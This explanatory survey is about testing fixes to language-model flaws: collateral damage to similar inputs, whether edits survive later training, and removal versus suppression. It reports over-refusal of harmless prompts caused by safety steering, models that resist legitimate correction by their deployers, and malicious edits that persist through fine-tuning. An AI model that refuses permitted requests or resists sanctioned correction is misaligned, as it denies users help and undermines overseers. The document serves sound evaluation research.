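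Adding questions to the existing benchmarks wouldn't have helped, because a larger test only measures the same abilities more precisely. Comparing the old and new models' answers in ordinary conversations might have helped. Such a comparison can reveal that a model now responds differently to people asking for advice, even if nobody has thought to write a test for flattery. It can't show whether the change is an improvement, so someone would still have had to read the conversations where the answers changed most.

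## Damage to inputs that resemble the flaw

A fix is most likely to spoil correct answers to questions that resemble the flaw, and general benchmarks contain few such questions. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 questions in a general exam mention grapefruit, and a fix to the health assistant spoils its correct answers to half of them. The exam score falls by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. To find this damage, testers have to write questions that closely resemble the flaw.

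Suppose a model wrongly answers the question "I take simvastatin every evening. Is it safe to have grapefruit for breakfast?" A lexical neighbour keeps a key word and changes the rest, as in "Why does grapefruit taste bitter?" A structural neighbour keeps the form of the question and changes the key words, as in "I take pravastatin every evening. Is it safe to have toast for breakfast?" A good fix changes neither neighbour's answer, but a crude one might add a drug warning to the first or answer "no" to the second.

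### Why damage collects near the fix

Inputs that share words or structure tend to produce similar internal activity, so a change that alters the output for one of them tends to alter it for the others. With ROME, it is possible to calculate how much. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method and treat one layer's weights as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key is the internal activity at the end of a subject's name, and the value is what the layer outputs in response. An edit changes the value for one key, k\*. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the share of that change that reaches another subject, with key k:

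share = (C⁻¹k\* · k) / (C⁻¹k\* · k\*)

C summarizes how keys vary in ordinary text. If we ignore C and k\* is (3, 4), a subject with the key (4, 3) receives 24/25, or 96%, of the change, while one with the key (4, −3) receives none. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) confirmed on GPT-J that two facts about the same subject have almost identical keys, so editing one applies nearly all of the change to the other.

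In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of similarity by varying the names of invented places. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 made-up facts about which country a place is in, then measured how many real facts it had forgotten. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, and two groups had realistic names with one or two pieces replaced by random ones.

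Accuracy on real facts fell by 2.1 points with the identifiers, by 3.8 and 7.2 points with the two mixtures, and by 10.3 points with the realistic names. The groups that caused larger drops were also those for which the model's internal activity, before any training, was more similar to its activity for real cities. With a million new facts, accuracy fell by 39 points for realistic names and by at most 4 for identifiers, although the model learned all the facts in both cases, so similarity mattered much more than the amount of new information.

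The damage is partly avoidable. In a related experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights was much less effective.

### Neighbourhood tests for edited facts

In 2022, Meng and colleagues found that randomly chosen questions are a poor test for this kind of damage. On ZsRE, which tests locality with a question about an unrelated fact, all seven editing methods they compared scored within about one percentage point of the unedited GPT-2 XL's 24.2%. They therefore gave each edit in CounterFact ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. For example, if an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one such prompt is "The native language of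 Montesquieu is". The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the model still assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one.

The new test showed a large difference between methods that had earlier scored about the same. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 78.1%. It scored 75.4% after ROME and 40.4% after simple fine-tuning, which had lowered its ZsRE score by only one point.

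A year later, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the prompts harder by putting the edited fact in front of each one. The model now reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". Users do much the same when they mention grapefruit and then ask about something else. These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, in percent:

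| Model | Original prompts | With the edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The extra sentence also causes errors in the unedited model, so the damage from an edit is the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. Adding the sentence widens this gap from 4 points to 30 for ROME and from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, but only from 4 to 9 for limited fine-tuning. However, limited fine-tuning is also less effective as an editing method. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, it made the new answer more likely than the old one on 48% of paraphrases, compared with 99% for ROME.

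*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the harder test with another set of facts and got a similar result, 62% before ROME and 30% after it. The researchers traced much of the failure to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words. After the edit, parts of the model attended too strongly to the edited subject's name. When the researchers copied the original model's attention pattern into ten consecutive layers of the edited model, the probability of the wrong answer fell by more than half.

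### Harmless requests that look harmful

When the flaw is a behaviour, such as helping with dangerous requests, the inputs that resemble it are harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand, including questions about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything.

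Röttger and colleagues measured the side effects of a simple fix, which was to give a Mistral model a standing instruction to behave safely. Without the instruction, the model complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Adding it reduced unsafe answers, but outright refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%, and partial refusals from 0.8% to 9.2%. The researchers attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

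Steering can cause the same problem, since a push towards refusal affects harmless prompts too. Conditional activation steering (CAST), by Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, applies the push selectively. It uses two patterns of activity, v for refusal and c for harmful prompts, and works like a switch:

1. At a chosen layer, CAST measures how closely the prompt's internal activity aligns with c.
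2. If the alignment is on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds a multiple of v to the activity in later layers, and the model tends to refuse.
3. Otherwise, the model runs exactly as before.

In Lee and colleagues' own test on the model Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. The 500 harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. The test therefore showed that the switch stays off for ordinary requests, but it did not measure how the switch affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

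### Four hundred confirmed failures

PatchBench, by Canesse and colleagues, tests for this kind of damage. It contains 50 failures for each of eight models. A language model compared pairs of harmful answers, and the results were used to rank the answers, much as Elo ratings rank chess players. The researchers then read the top 200 answers for each model and kept the 50 that gave the clearest practical help with something harmful. Weapons account for 38.5% of the final set, cyberattacks for 36%, and crime, fraud and abuse for the rest.

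Each model needs its own set of prompts, because the models fail on different ones and there is nothing to repair where a model already refuses. Cyberattacks make up 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures, while crime, fraud and abuse make up 54% of Qwen2.5-3B's. Of the 309 distinct prompts in the bank, 241 appear for only one model. That figure somewhat exaggerates the differences, because a prompt may have worked on a second model without reaching that model's top 50.

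For each failure, a language model called Mistral Large writes 29 neighbours:

- 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, a French and a Spanish translation, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar
- five harmless lexical neighbours, which reuse the main harmful words
- five harmless structural neighbours, which keep the form of the request, including any list of multiple-choice answers

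Canesse and colleagues calculate two scores from the fixed model's responses:

correction = share of the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants that the model refuses

preservation = share of the ten harmless neighbours that the model does not refuse

They tested four steering methods on four models. AST pushes every prompt towards refusal, and CAST adds the switch. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push for each prompt and adds a second push that counteracts refusal on harmless ones. AlphaSteer calculates a push designed to vanish when the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmless prompts. Each cell gives correction first and preservation second, in percent.

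| Model | No steering | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

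Every method made the models refuse many more harmful variants. The unsteered models already refused 18% to 40% of them, so the increase in refusals measures the fix better than the final refusal rate. AST usually corrected the most variants, but with it Gemma answered only 28% of the harmless neighbours. AlphaSteer's result on Qwen shows that a fix can be much more selective. On Llama, no method came close to that selectivity, and even the best one reduced preservation by 23 points.

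The researchers chose each method's settings using separate prompts of the same kinds, including harmless prompts similar to those that trigger the flaw, so they had a fair chance to find settings that avoided these losses.

### What a general exam missed

Canesse and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. The study's main finding comes from comparing the losses on the two tests.

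| Fix | Points lost on MMLU | Points of preservation lost |
|---|---|---|
| CAST on Llama 8B | 0.07 | 26.3 |
| CAST on Gemma 4B | 0.52 | 22.0 |
| AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B | 10.29 | 3.4 |
| AlphaSteer on Gemma 4B | 10.20 | 4.0 |

CAST made Llama refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours it used to answer, but a developer who checked only MMLU would conclude that CAST had done almost no harm. This is probably because most exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, so CAST's switch stays off and the model answers as before. Harmless neighbours do resemble harmful requests, so the switch sometimes turns on for them by mistake.

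AlphaSteer showed the opposite pattern. It left most of the near neighbours undamaged but lowered both models' exam scores by about ten points, so a test of near neighbours can't replace a general test either. On Gemma, a different method does better on each test.

The study gives no error bars, on the grounds that the models' answers don't vary between runs, but a different 50 failures would have given different scores. Each preservation score comes from 500 harmless prompts, ten per failure. For CAST on Llama, the standard error would be about 2 points if the prompts were independent, and about 6 if all ten prompts for a failure always got the same result. A loss of 26 points is much larger than either estimate, but the three-point difference in preservation between CAST and AlphaSteer on Llama could be due to chance.

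### Overblocking by words and by structure

Canesse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unnecessary refusal. In lexical overblocking, the model refuses a harmless prompt because it contains words from the harmful one. After a grapefruit fix with this fault, the assistant would refuse to explain why the fruit tastes bitter. In structural overblocking, the model refuses a harmless prompt because it has the same form as the harmful one, even without the harmful words. With this fault, the assistant would refuse the question about pravastatin and toast.

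AST caused overblocking on both structural and lexical neighbours. AlphaSteer's losses on Llama were mostly on structural neighbours. These are half of the harmless neighbours, so if the lexical ones were unaffected, an overall loss of 23 points would mean a loss of about 47 points on the structural ones. CAST's losses were greater on structural neighbours for Llama and on lexical neighbours for Gemma, so the kind of overblocking depends on the model as well as the method.

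Distinguishing lexical from structural overblocking could help developers improve a fix. CAST learns its pattern for harmful prompts by contrasting them with ordinary instructions. Any difference between the two groups, including vocabulary and layout, can become part of the pattern. Adding harmless prompts that use the same words as the harmful ones might reduce lexical overblocking, and adding harmless prompts in the same format might reduce structural overblocking. Nobody has yet tested this on PatchBench.

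### How far the scores can be trusted

A classifier called WildGuard labels each response as a refusal or an answer. Three people labelled a sample of 202 responses, and WildGuard agreed with their majority label on 92.6%. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly labelled four answers as refusals. The preservation scores are therefore probably a little too high and the correction scores a little too low. Canesse and colleagues argue that these errors affect all methods equally, but 202 responses are too few to check that for each method on each model.

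Both scores measure only refusal. A model that replied to every harmless prompt with fluent nonsense would probably get a perfect preservation score. This score may therefore make AST look better than it is. AST lowered the MMLU scores of three of the four models by between 17 and 22 points, and the models may have given worse answers than before to some of the harmless prompts they didn't refuse. The correction score can instead be too low, because it counts a reply that sidesteps a harmful request without refusing it as a failure.

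The losses also depend on the source of the neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote them from the same instructions, the average ranking of the four methods stayed the same, but CAST's loss of preservation grew from 26.3 to 37.6 points on Llama and from 22.0 to 33.2 on Gemma. Neither set includes questions from real users, so neither measures how often a model would refuse unnecessarily in practice.

The four models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the ranking of methods didn't hold on a larger one. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion weights, AST preserved 94.5% of harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer 74.8%, the reverse of the usual order. AST also corrected less there (62.5%, compared with 79.7% for AlphaSteer), so it may have preserved more neighbours only because it was applied more weakly. All of these results use one strength setting per method and model. Comparing methods at the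 same level of correction would show whether one is more selective than another.

### Extending the test to facts and reasoning

PatchBench is fairly easy to score because the correct outcome is the same for every harmless neighbour: the model doesn't refuse. A version for factual flaws would need a separate answer key for each neighbour. It would start from the model's real mistakes, rather than invented falsehoods like CounterFact's, and keep only neighbours that the model answered correctly before the fix. Some neighbours should have the opposite answer from that of the corrected question. Otherwise, an assistant that had learned to call every food unsafe with every drug could pass. The test would also have to exclude, or score separately, any question whose answer should change because of the fix.

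For flaws in reasoning, formal logic can determine which answers are correct. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a reasoning pattern as the form of an argument without its content. Suppose a model is given the premise that the light is on whenever the alarm is set, and wrongly infers that the light is off when the alarm is not set. A fix should correct the same mistake in an argument about medicine. It should also preserve the valid inference that the alarm is not set when the light is off, which closely resembles the mistake because it uses the same words in almost the same structure.

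Lei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one pattern at a time and measured the effect on others. Larger updates carried over better to new examples of the same pattern but did more damage to other patterns. They also identified the internal connections that contribute most to each pattern. The more of these connections two patterns shared, the more an edit to one affected the other. They measured interference as the absolute change in accuracy, which counts improvements as well as harm. A reasoning benchmark would need to count negative flips (answers that change from right to wrong) separately.

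## Whether a fix survives later training

A fix that passes all the tests described so far may still not survive later training, which can weaken it through decay or recovery. In decay, routine updates on data unrelated to the flaw weaken the fix as a side effect, as might happen when the health assistant is trained to book appointments. In recovery, training on related material, such as other questions about statins, brings the old behaviour back. Relearning tests deliberately cause recovery to find out whether a fix removed the flaw or only hid it.

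### Edits before and after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how much edits decayed across 254 experimental configurations. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND to make 100, 1,000 or 10,000 factual edits to language models, then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material, mostly commonsense questions. Some runs trained all the weights, while others trained only a small correction to them, using LoRA or a variant called DoRA.

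The fall in the success rate can hide broken edits, just as a change in accuracy can hide negative flips. Cheng and colleagues therefore also follow each edit individually:

edit flip ratio = number of edits that worked before the later training but fail after it / number that worked before it

Suppose 800 of 1,000 edits work at first. Later training breaks 200 of them, but 100 of the 200 failed edits begin to work. The success rate falls from 80% to 70%, or by 10 points, while the edit flip ratio is 200/800, or 25%. The two are related as follows:

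fall in success rate = (success rate before × edit flip ratio) − (failure rate before × share of failed edits that begin to work)

Failed edits sometimes begin to work after fine-tuning. One edit was meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated questions, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can suppress one another, and that fine-tuning erases some of the competing edits. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more likely to answer "English" to any question about a language. Fine-tuning an unedited copy and asking it the same question would help distinguish these explanations.

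The paper's abstract reports a flip ratio of 25.27% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J, but the results in the body don't support it. With 10,000 edits, the success rate fell by 39.84 points, from 89.81% to 49.97%. By the equation above, a flip ratio of 25.27% could explain a drop of at most 22.7 points. Other flip ratios also conflict with the success rates. For example, all 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact worked both before and after DoRA training, yet the paper gives a flip ratio of 2%. The flip ratio is a useful measure, but these published values are unreliable.

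The success rates give a clearer picture. These are the results for 1,000 edits on ZsRE, in percent:

| Model | Editing method | Before later training | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 10.22 |
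| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

With AlphaEdit on Llama 2, LoRA lowered the success rate from 93.23% to 50.45%. That is a fall of 42.78 points, and dividing it by the starting rate gives a relative loss of 45.9%. For MEMIT on the same model, the relative loss was only 9.5%. (The paper's own table of relative losses appears to swap the LoRA and DoRA columns, so these figures come from the success rates.)

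Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's. This is clearly true on Llama 2 with LoRA, and on GPT2-XL when they trained all the weights. But the two methods did equally well in the GPT-J rows above, and with LoRA on GPT2-XL, MEMIT lost slightly more of its edits (44.1%, compared with 41.5% for AlphaEdit). After LoRA on Llama 2, AlphaEdit still had more working edits than MEMIT despite losing a larger share, because half of MEMIT's had failed from the start.

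Some edits hardly decayed. Training all the weights of GPT-J lowered the success rate of either method's edits by less than half a point, and the success rate of MEMIT's edits on GPT2-XL rose by 3.37 points. The tables contain some errors, including a row of Llama 2 results that appears under both ZsRE and CounterFact, which makes small differences between cells unreliable. Later training often destroys a large share of edits but sometimes leaves nearly all of them intact, and this pattern appears in too many rows to be a copying error.

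### Why AlphaEdit's changes may be fragile

AlphaEdit tries to prevent collateral damage by changing the weights only where ordinary text doesn't use them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this also makes its edits easy to erase. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. Before editing a layer, AlphaEdit examines the internal activity that existing knowledge produces there. It looks for directions in which this activity is almost zero, known as the null space.
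2. It restricts its weight changes to those directions. Ordinary text hardly activates them, so the model's other answers stay nearly the same.
3. The activity for the edited fact does extend partly into the null space, so the answer to that question changes.
4. Later training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on new text. That text hardly uses the null space either, so the errors don't depend on what the weights do there.
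5. Training can therefore overwrite the edit without any penalty.

A layer with two inputs illustrates this explanation and shows where it is incomplete. Suppose ordinary text always produces activity of the form (x, 0), while the edited fact produces (1, 0.5). AlphaEdit can add 2 to the second weight, which raises the output for the edited fact by 1 without changing the output for ordinary text. Later training on ordinary text could set that weight to any value without affecting the output for such text. But the simplest form of training would leave the weight unchanged, because it changes each weight in proportion to the activity passing through it, which is zero here.

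Something else must therefore disturb the edit. LoRA builds its correction from a matrix that starts with random values, so it can alter unused directions by chance. Training can also change earlier layers so that the edited fact no longer produces the activations that trigger the edit.

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggests that later training can undo edits even without overwriting the weights that hold them. After making 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, they trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed, and just 60.3% of the edits still worked.

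The paper also concludes that training only some of the layers erases more edits than training all of them, but this is doubtful because the comparison gives Llama 2 a success rate of 90.55% after training all its layers. In the main results, 90.55% is the rate for GPT2-XL, and Llama 2 scores between 48.6% and 56.9%.

### How much untouched knowledge decays

Any further training makes a model forget some of what it knew, so the right control for a fix's decay is knowledge that the model already had and nobody edited. Comparing the two helps show whether the fix was fragile or the later training was harsh. If an assistant loses 20% of its corrected drug facts during later training and 20% of its other drug facts, the corrections are as durable as the rest of its knowledge. If it loses 20% of the corrected facts and 2% of the others, the fix is fragile.

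Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made this comparison. They chose 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, all of which the original model knew with some confidence. They then edited the first group with several methods, fine-tuned the models and tested both groups. To keep the later training unrelated, they removed any text that shared a significant word with the tested facts. These are the percentages of facts that Llama 3 8B still gave correctly after training on general instructions and answers, where "correctly" means with the edited answer for the edited facts:

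| Facts | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 37.4 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Untouched | 82.4 | 83.1 | 81.7 |

ROME's edits decayed far more than the model's existing knowledge, even though an edited model typically gives the new answer a probability above 99%, much higher than for facts it learned in its original training. A high probability right after an edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit will last.

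MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate edits, seems to match the control, but the result depends on the starting point. The share of MALMEN's edits that worked fell from 100% to 81.5% during later training. The untouched facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the model was edited, and they changed little during later training, so by that comparison MALMEN's edits were less durable. On GPT-2 XL, however, Wen and Zhang also trained a model that they had never edited, and it ended up with a similar share of the untouched facts. If that is the baseline, MALMEN's edits decay about as much as ordinary knowledge. A study should report the untouched facts before the fix, after the fix and after later training.

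The control has another weakness, because all the edits were false. A model taught that Apple developed Windows Mobile still has much other knowledge linking Windows with Microsoft, which may help later training undo the edit. A correction that makes the model's knowledge more consistent might last longer. To test this, researchers would have to correct real mistakes and compare the corrections with true facts that the model knew equally well.

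*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much knowledge models lose in ordinary training. It compares almost 30 models before and after common kinds of further training and counts the questions that they answered correctly before but incorrectly after. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was higher on questions about culture and general knowledge, and usually lower in larger models.

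They also correct for lucky guesses, which matter when a test of persistence uses multiple-choice questions. If each question has k options, the share of apparent forgetting to expect from guessing is:

chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%, this is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2% of the questions. The formula is approximate because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random.

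### Choosing the later training

A fix that lasts through one kind of training may not last through another. In Wen and Zhang's experiments on GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits did worst of the single-edit methods after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but best after training on short factual sentences written in the same form as the edits. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their tests with training on HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, instead of commonsense questions. Fewer edits survived in five of the six. The largest gap was for 100 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, where the success rate was 75.6% with HotpotQA and 89.9% with commonsense questions.

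Further fixes are also a form of later training. Yang and colleagues found that batches of MEMIT edits disrupted one another, and *HiEdit* (2026) reports that, with several existing methods, the earliest edits degrade most as thousands more are made. In *MetaKE* (2026), AlphaEdit held up better than MEMIT through as many as 5,000 successive edits to GPT2-XL, whereas Cheng and colleagues found the reverse for fine-tuning. So a developer who expects to make many small corrections might reasonably choose a different method from one who expects to fine-tune on new tasks.

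The amount of later training also has to be comparable, because light training can make any fix look durable. Wen and Zhang trained each edited model until it reached the same score on the new task, so every edit had to survive about the same amount of learning. This is fairer than using a fixed number of steps, because some models need more steps than others to learn the same thing.

Without that information, the contrast between GPT-J and Llama 2 is hard to interpret. When all the weights were trained, GPT-J kept nearly all its edits, while Llama 2 lost most of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J is more robust because one of its weight matrices is larger, but by their figures that matrix is only about 14% larger, which seems too little to explain the difference.

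Whether a fix survives also depends on which weights the later training changes. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers after the fortieth. The edited facts lasted as well as the unedited ones. Training a group of five layers did the most damage when the edited layer was in the middle of the group. These results seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that edits fail even when training leaves the edited layers unchanged.

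The order of the layers may explain the difference. Training earlier layers changes the activity that reaches an edited layer, while training later layers doesn't. Cheng and colleagues also tested hundreds of edits spread over several layers, while Wen and Zhang tested one edit at a time. Either way, freezing layers makes the model learn its new task more slowly, and a model with many edits may have few layers left to train.

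A company should test whether its fix survives the training it plans to do, plus at least one different kind in case the plan changes. If outsiders will fine-tune the model, the company can't know what data they will use, so it needs to test a wider range of training.

### Drawing a decay curve

A single test after training shows how much of a fix is left, but not how quickly it faded. Wen and Zhang followed one edit more closely. They used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained the model on unrelated web text:

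| Passes through the training data | Probability of "Apple" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | Apple |
| 0.4 | 29.7% | Apple |
| 0.8 | 12.6% | Intel |
| 1.2 | 4.9% | Intel |
| 2.0 | Not among the top three | Intel |

Most of the decay occurred during the first half of the first pass through the data. A tester who checked only whether "Apple" was the most likely answer would have found no decay at 0.4 passes and complete failure at 0.8, although its probability had been falling throughout. The correct answer, Microsoft, didn't return to the top three. A model can be wrong in a new way after a fix decays, so the tester should record the model's answer as well as whether the fix still works.

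To draw a decay curve, developers save copies of the model during the later training, most of them near the start, and run the same tests on every copy. The curve plots the share of initially successful repairs that still work against the amount of training. The chart also needs a line for knowledge the fix did not target and another for the original, unfixed model given the same training. This last line shows how often the new training would produce the desired answers without the fix. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the lines could vary by chance.

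The tests should include near neighbours and cases outside the repair set. After further training, an assistant might still answer the fifty grapefruit conversations correctly but go back to putting grapefruit in meal plans.

### Fixes to behaviour

For a gradual behaviour, such as writing answers that are too long, testers can measure how much of the original improvement remains. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, altered the weights of five models to strengthen the internal activity associated with brief answers, then trained them further. Their measure of preservation is:

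preservation = (length before the fix − length after later training) / (length before the fix − length after the fix)

A preservation of 1 means the whole improvement remains, and 0 means none does. On SOLAR-10.7B, the fix cut the average answer from 126.5 tokens to 72.1. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the average was 128.2 tokens, which gives a preservation of −0.03. Three Llama models kept the whole effect after the same training, and the average preservation across all five models was 0.73. Results from one model may therefore not apply to another.

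Later training can also produce the desired behaviour by itself, which makes the fix appear to survive better than it did. After a second kind of training, which rewarded answers that got high scores from a scoring model, average preservation was 1.03. But when Glass and colleagues gave the same training to models without the fix, those models' answers also became shorter, falling from 107.8 tokens to 95.9. Models with the fix averaged 59.4 tokens, so the fix itself accounted for a reduction of 36.5 tokens, or 77% of its original effect of 47.1.

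Later training reversed at most 0.79% of the fix's change to the weights in any run, even in runs where the old behaviour returned completely. Finding the fix still present in the weights is therefore no evidence that it still works.

The same study also changed how readily the models refuse requests. About one in a thousand examples in the general instructions went against that change, and training on them reversed 69% of it on average. Ordinary data often contain a few relevant examples, so decay can't always be clearly distinguished from recovery. A report on persistence should estimate how many such examples the later training data contained.

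The effects of broader behavioural training can fade too. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two versions of a model that other researchers had trained to behave better in simulated dilemmas, and trained both further on ordinary, harmless instructions. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement. The other, which had first been trained on documents about the intended principles, had lost 39%. Scores on a difficult science exam rose during the further training, so a developer who looked only at the exam would have missed the loss. Each result comes from a single training run, and the version that kept more of its improvement had also received more training on the subject.

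The effects of other behavioural training have lasted. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), good behaviour that models learned in their first stage of training lasted through another 728 million tokens of harmless training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Anthropic's Claude models on documents about their intended character improved them, and that the improvements did not fade during later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. But a comparison model trained without the documents also behaved better after the reinforcement learning, so the later training supported the fix and was a weaker test of it than unrelated training would be.

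*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers trained models on harmful material. One model had first received reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, and its score on a broad measure of behaviour fell by 0.08. The score of a model without that earlier training fell by 0.36.

In several of these studies, behaviour lasted longer when the model had learned it from a large amount of varied material. Wen and Zhang offer a similar explanation for facts, since models are trained on ordinary facts in many different wordings but on edited ones in only a few. Variety is a reasonable explanation, but the longer-lasting fixes usually also involved more training. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to change the variety while holding the amount of training constant.

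### When a fix should not last

A fix should survive later training only if it is correct. Suppose the developers misread the medical advice and teach the assistant that grapefruit is dangerous with every statin, including pravastatin. If that fix lasts through every later update, patients will keep getting the wrong answer, and a high persistence score will measure how hard the mistake is to remove.

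The same problem arises when someone deliberately edits a model to spread false information. Companies often download a model and fine-tune it for their own use. If a malicious edit survives the fine-tuning, the company's product inherits it. Cheng and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for studying decay. In their results, almost 99% of AlphaEdit's 1,000 edits on ZsRE still worked after all the weights of GPT-J were fine-tuned. Even where fine-tuning erased most edits, the company wouldn't know whether the harmful ones were among them. Fine-tuning a model for another purpose therefore doesn't replace checking where it came from and testing what it does.

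Trained behaviour can also persist against the wishes of people who are entitled to change it. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) examined cases in which a model keeps to its earlier training despite a legitimate instruction from the company deploying it. Further fine-tuning didn't reliably make the models more responsive, and in some conditions made them less so.

Developers usually want a fix to survive unrelated training but to change when they deliberately correct it. A decay curve measures only how well the fix survives unrelated training. To test how easily a fix can be corrected, developers can make a harmless trial fix, such as teaching the assistant a fictitious clinic's opening hours, and then measure how many examples it takes to teach it different hours.

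## Telling a removed flaw from a hidden one

When a fixed assistant starts calling grapefruit safe again after a later update, the update may have retaught it that answer, or the original fix may have only suppressed the flaw. To find out which, researchers retrain the model briefly, examine its internal activity, or change the setting it works in. Each method can mislead unless they compare the results with those from a model that never had the flaw.

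### The standard for removal

The standard requires a control model, g, in addition to the flawed model f and the fixed model f′. Developers train g in the same way as f, but without whatever caused the flaw. For the health assistant, they would leave out the web pages that call grapefruit safe with simvastatin, then teach g the correct answer, as they did with f′.

A fix removes a flaw if f′ differs from g no more than a second copy of g would. This must hold for its answers, internal activity and response to further training. A fix suppresses a flaw if f′ answers like g in ordinary use but one of the other measurements shows that f′ retains more of the old behaviour than g does.

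The comparison with a second copy is necessary because training is partly random. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts, had them unlearn some, and compared the results with control models that never saw those facts. Retraining the same control typically shifted the log probability of an answer by up to 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability, so a smaller difference between f′ and g is not evidence that anything remains.

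Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition for single facts. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine two worlds that differ only in that date, with a model trained in each and the same fix applied to both. If the fix removes the date, nobody can tell from the fixed weights which world a model comes from. In symbols:

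I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after the fix, and Y is the true answer. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information the weights contain about Y. With two equally likely dates, it lies between 0 and 1. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data. Nobody can calculate I for a large model because that would take a great many training runs, so the practical tests are attempts to estimate it.

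### Alike on every question

Two fixes can produce identical answers and still differ inside the network. Suppose one unit in a toy network adds 6 to the score of the answer "safe" whenever a question mentions grapefruit and simvastatin together. One fix changes the unit's weight on "safe" from 6 to 0. Another leaves that weight alone and trains a second unit, active on exactly the same questions, to subtract 6. After either fix, the net effect on the score of "safe" is 0 for every possible question.

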